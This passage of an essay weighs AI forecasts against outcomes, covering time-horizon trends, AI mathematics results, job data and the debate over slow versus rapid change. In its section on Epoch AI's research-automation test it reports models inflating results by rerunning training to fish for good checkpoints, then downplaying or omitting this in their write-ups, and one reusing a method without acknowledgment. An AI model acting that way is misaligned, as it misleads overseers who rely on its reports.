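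He misjudged both the software and the job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and talk to patients, so a program that read every scan perfectly would still leave them with work. A student who took his advice in 2016 would have missed a good career even if the software had turned out as he forecast.

In 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. In July 2021 he wrote that he hadn't expected self-driving to be so hard, but that the difficulty was obvious in retrospect.

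By then another company, Waymo, had been running a public driverless taxi service in part of Phoenix since October 2020. In the spring of 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Someone who concluded from Musk's record that driverless cars were a fantasy would also have been wrong.

### Chess, and a wall

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for the RAND Corporation that made fun of AI researchers' promises and noted that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to MIT's chess program, Mac Hack. Dreyfus replied that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting that computers would never play well.

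His reply is reasonable, since he never said how long programs would keep playing badly. But he also argued that good players see at once which part of the board matters, and that counting through moves was a poor substitute for this. Dreyfus was right that Deep Blue didn't play as people do, but it still beat Kasparov by counting through about 200 million positions a second.

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine *Nautilus*, that making neural networks larger would not give them reliable understanding. He wanted researchers to combine them with older software that manipulates symbols. ChatGPT came out eight months later. Marcus has since said that he never claimed progress would stop. In 2024 he wrote that the problems he had described, such as made-up facts and unreliable reasoning, remained.

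Marcus has a point about reliability, and he can fairly say that agents which run code and check proofs are closer to what he recommended than the models of 2022 were. But "hitting a wall" suggests that progress is about to stop, and readers who took the title at face value would have been unprepared for what followed. Marcus was more definite in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast AI breakthroughs in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but the breakthroughs arrived in little more than a year.

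Sceptics seldom bet on their doubts, so the mathematician Daniel Litt deserves credit for doing so. In March 2025 he mocked predictions that AI would be better than people at everything, and the argument that followed led to the bet. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he has since conceded that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal.

### Who did best over the past 18 months?

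Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to eighteen months.

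The table gives some of his figures. FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of programming. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress that Daniel Kokotajlo helped write after leaving OpenAI. Annualised revenue is roughly a company's latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
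| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
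| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

The last row is the most striking. The researchers in that survey, who had published at top conferences, typically gave an estimate about 28 years too late. Todd wasn't much better, giving a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd says AI seems to have solved it, but formally validating the result could take several years. In November AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers.

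The Forecasting Research Institute had found a similar pattern earlier. Experts in 2022 expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big tech says superintelligent AI is in sight*. Google DeepMind's model reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, with 35 points out of 42.

Todd says he was wrong to think of a test score's rise from 2 to 4 percent as a small step. On many tests, it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, since the score doubles in both cases. A score that keeps doubling seems barely to move for years and then quickly reaches the top of the scale.

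### What are the limits of Todd's method?

The period is short, and AI improved unusually fast during it, so forecasters who expected an average pace look worse than they would have in a slower period. Todd says he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and set several forecasts halfway between it and the earlier, slower trend. That was sensible at the time, even though the forecasts turned out too low.

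The questions also aren't independent. If models get better at reasoning, mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all rise together. Ten forecasts may therefore provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Forecasting panels also prefer questions with clear numerical answers, which are often about the skills that AI companies can train most easily.

Todd is a founder of 80,000 Hours, which thinks AI may soon become extremely powerful, so he was assessing his own side. He did include evidence against himself. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have greatly affected employment or economic output by now, and it hasn't.

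One of the five things people mean by calling AI hype is that it won't improve as fast as its makers say, and that prediction has held up poorly since 2024. Forecasts of AI's economic effects need to be judged separately.

### What can the best systems do?

The *Remote Labor Index* is one of the more demanding tests because it uses real freelance projects that people were paid to do, such as design and data work. Judges decide whether a client would find the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent.

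This is an enormous improvement in thirteen months, though the agent still fails on most projects. Anthropic's own table lists two other strong models at about 21 percent, so anyone buying "AI" for freelance work should ask which model they are getting.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success at different task lengths. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 percent. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

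The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow tenfold in a year.

Statisticians trust the trend more than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the earlier analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a plausible error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a reported ten hours might really be as little as four hours or as much as 23. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal jumps on the chart aren't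 equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Forecasts of these horizons have also fluctuated. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). November's 27 hours is close to her first guess, but the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

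Mathematics has moved faster still. In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems that mathematicians had written as a test (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In October OpenAI released 372 papers of new results. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, Mowshowitz reports (2026, *AI #196*). djbinder judges that AI is now superhuman at finding solutions to open problems (2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

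Proofs are excellent evidence of what AI can do, but a theorem may have no commercial value, so they are a poor guide to next year's economy. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he has no doubt that some of the ideas will eventually lead to one.

### What can't they do yet?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method, called SDPO, teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had not been exposed to the paper about SDPO each got 3,000 hours on powerful chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. Each had to come up with an idea, program it, run the experiments and interpret the results.

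Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15 percent after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from methods the model had already learned.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned its repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. A person would have to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of an automatic researcher.

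The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without acknowledgment, and still fell short of the original. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them. Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and they note that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

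METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model to write code or prove theorems by rewarding it whenever a computer confirms the answer, but they can't automatically check whether a research question was worth asking.

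Ordinary office work has this problem too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its index of general capability, some of its own staff's tasks. None met the standard it expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, both for the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

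These results are consistent with the chart, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and most jobs don't. But they mean people shouldn't read "27 hours" as "more than three days of an employee's work".

### Has the economy changed?

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, but at $100 billion a year, it is still less than a thousandth of the world's economic output. The evidence about AI's effect on jobs is mixed, even for young workers, whom most researchers expect it to affect first.

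Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers overall. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that the total number of employees had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that young people were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI.

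The three findings may fit together. An employer that expects to need fewer people usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, so newcomers suffer first and total employment barely changes. But software companies also hired far too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and software development is among the occupations most exposed to AI. Comparing young people with their peers removes the effect of a general slump, but not the effect of trouble in particular industries.

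People who predicted in 2023 that AI would empty offices within a couple of years have been wrong so far. People who say it has had no effect on employment may also be wrong, though the evidence that it has had an effect is weaker than the evidence that it can do mathematics.

### Why might capable systems change the economy slowly?

*AI as Normal Technology* was written before most of these results, but Narayanan and Kapoor expected something like the present mixture. They think AI will transform the economy over decades, through several steps that each have their own speed limit: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations gradually rearrange their work around them.

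Electricity is their favourite precedent. Early factories replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the work. A law firm that buys a chatbot for its existing staff may be at the first stage.

Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that about 40 percent of American adults had tried generative AI by 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. They expect even slower adoption in risky jobs, since a hospital, for example, can't test a new system on patients by trial and error. They think people will stay in charge and spend more and more of their working time controlling AI.

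At a conference in July 2026, Narayanan said that he and Kapoor weren't AI sceptics and regarded AI as comparable to the industrial revolution, although critics often take the "normal" in "normal technology" to mean unimpressive. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they wrote that anyone who came round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may not have understood it.

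If a bad model doesn't support the thesis and a brilliant one doesn't count against it, a reader may wonder what evidence could test it. They call their own view "almost tautological" in the same guide. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan's opponents think such a break is about to happen.

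### The case for rapid change

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) sets out the opposing view as three claims. The first is that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at almost every mental task. The third is that those systems will then change the world much faster than electricity did, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

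The best evidence is for the first claim. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, in the technical sense, within a year.

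Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The finding seems to conflict with Epoch AI's test, in which models could hardly invent anything. But AI can speed up a laboratory by doing the programming while people supply the ideas. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone:

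overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does half the work ten times faster, research goes 1.8 times faster. Speeding up that half by a factor of 1,000 would only raise the figure to about 2, because people would still be doing the other half at their old speed. If AI did nine-tenths of the work ten times faster, research would go more than five times faster. The argument for an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether AI learns to choose research questions and judge results, which it still does badly.

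The two camps also disagree about whether AI can improve without being used. *Lab vs. Life* reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that each wave of progress has to wait until the previous one is widely deployed, because developers need to learn from real use. Mathematics is a clear counterexample, since models went from a gold medal to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months without waiting for any industry to reorganise. But mathematics may be a special case, because a proof is right or wrong as soon as it is written, while a company that changes how it trains its managers may not know for years whether the change was a good idea.

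### What would count against each view?

Evidence from inside workplaces would be more useful than more theorems or another disappointing model. We would learn little from either of those, because both camps can explain them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if employment fell sharply across many occupations within two or three years, or if output per worker began to grow several times faster than it has for decades. They would also be wrong if hospitals, courts and banks quickly let AI make important decisions with no one checking them. A model that became excellent at messy work such as negotiation, without first learning from years of use by negotiators, would count against their claim about deployment.

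The case for rapid change would be weaker if AI wrote nearly all of the laboratories' code and progress were still no faster than it is now. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test with other inventions. If the models of late 2027 still can't produce a useful new method, Williams's first claim will look much less likely. His third claim could be wrong even if the others are right, for example if most offices still worked much as they do now five years after systems that outdid people at almost everything went on sale.

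Cotra's naive extrapolation ends in November 2027, so people will soon know whether it was right, provided the deadline isn't moved. Narayanan and Kapoor make a claim about decades, which could be disproved within a few years but can't be confirmed before the 2040s.
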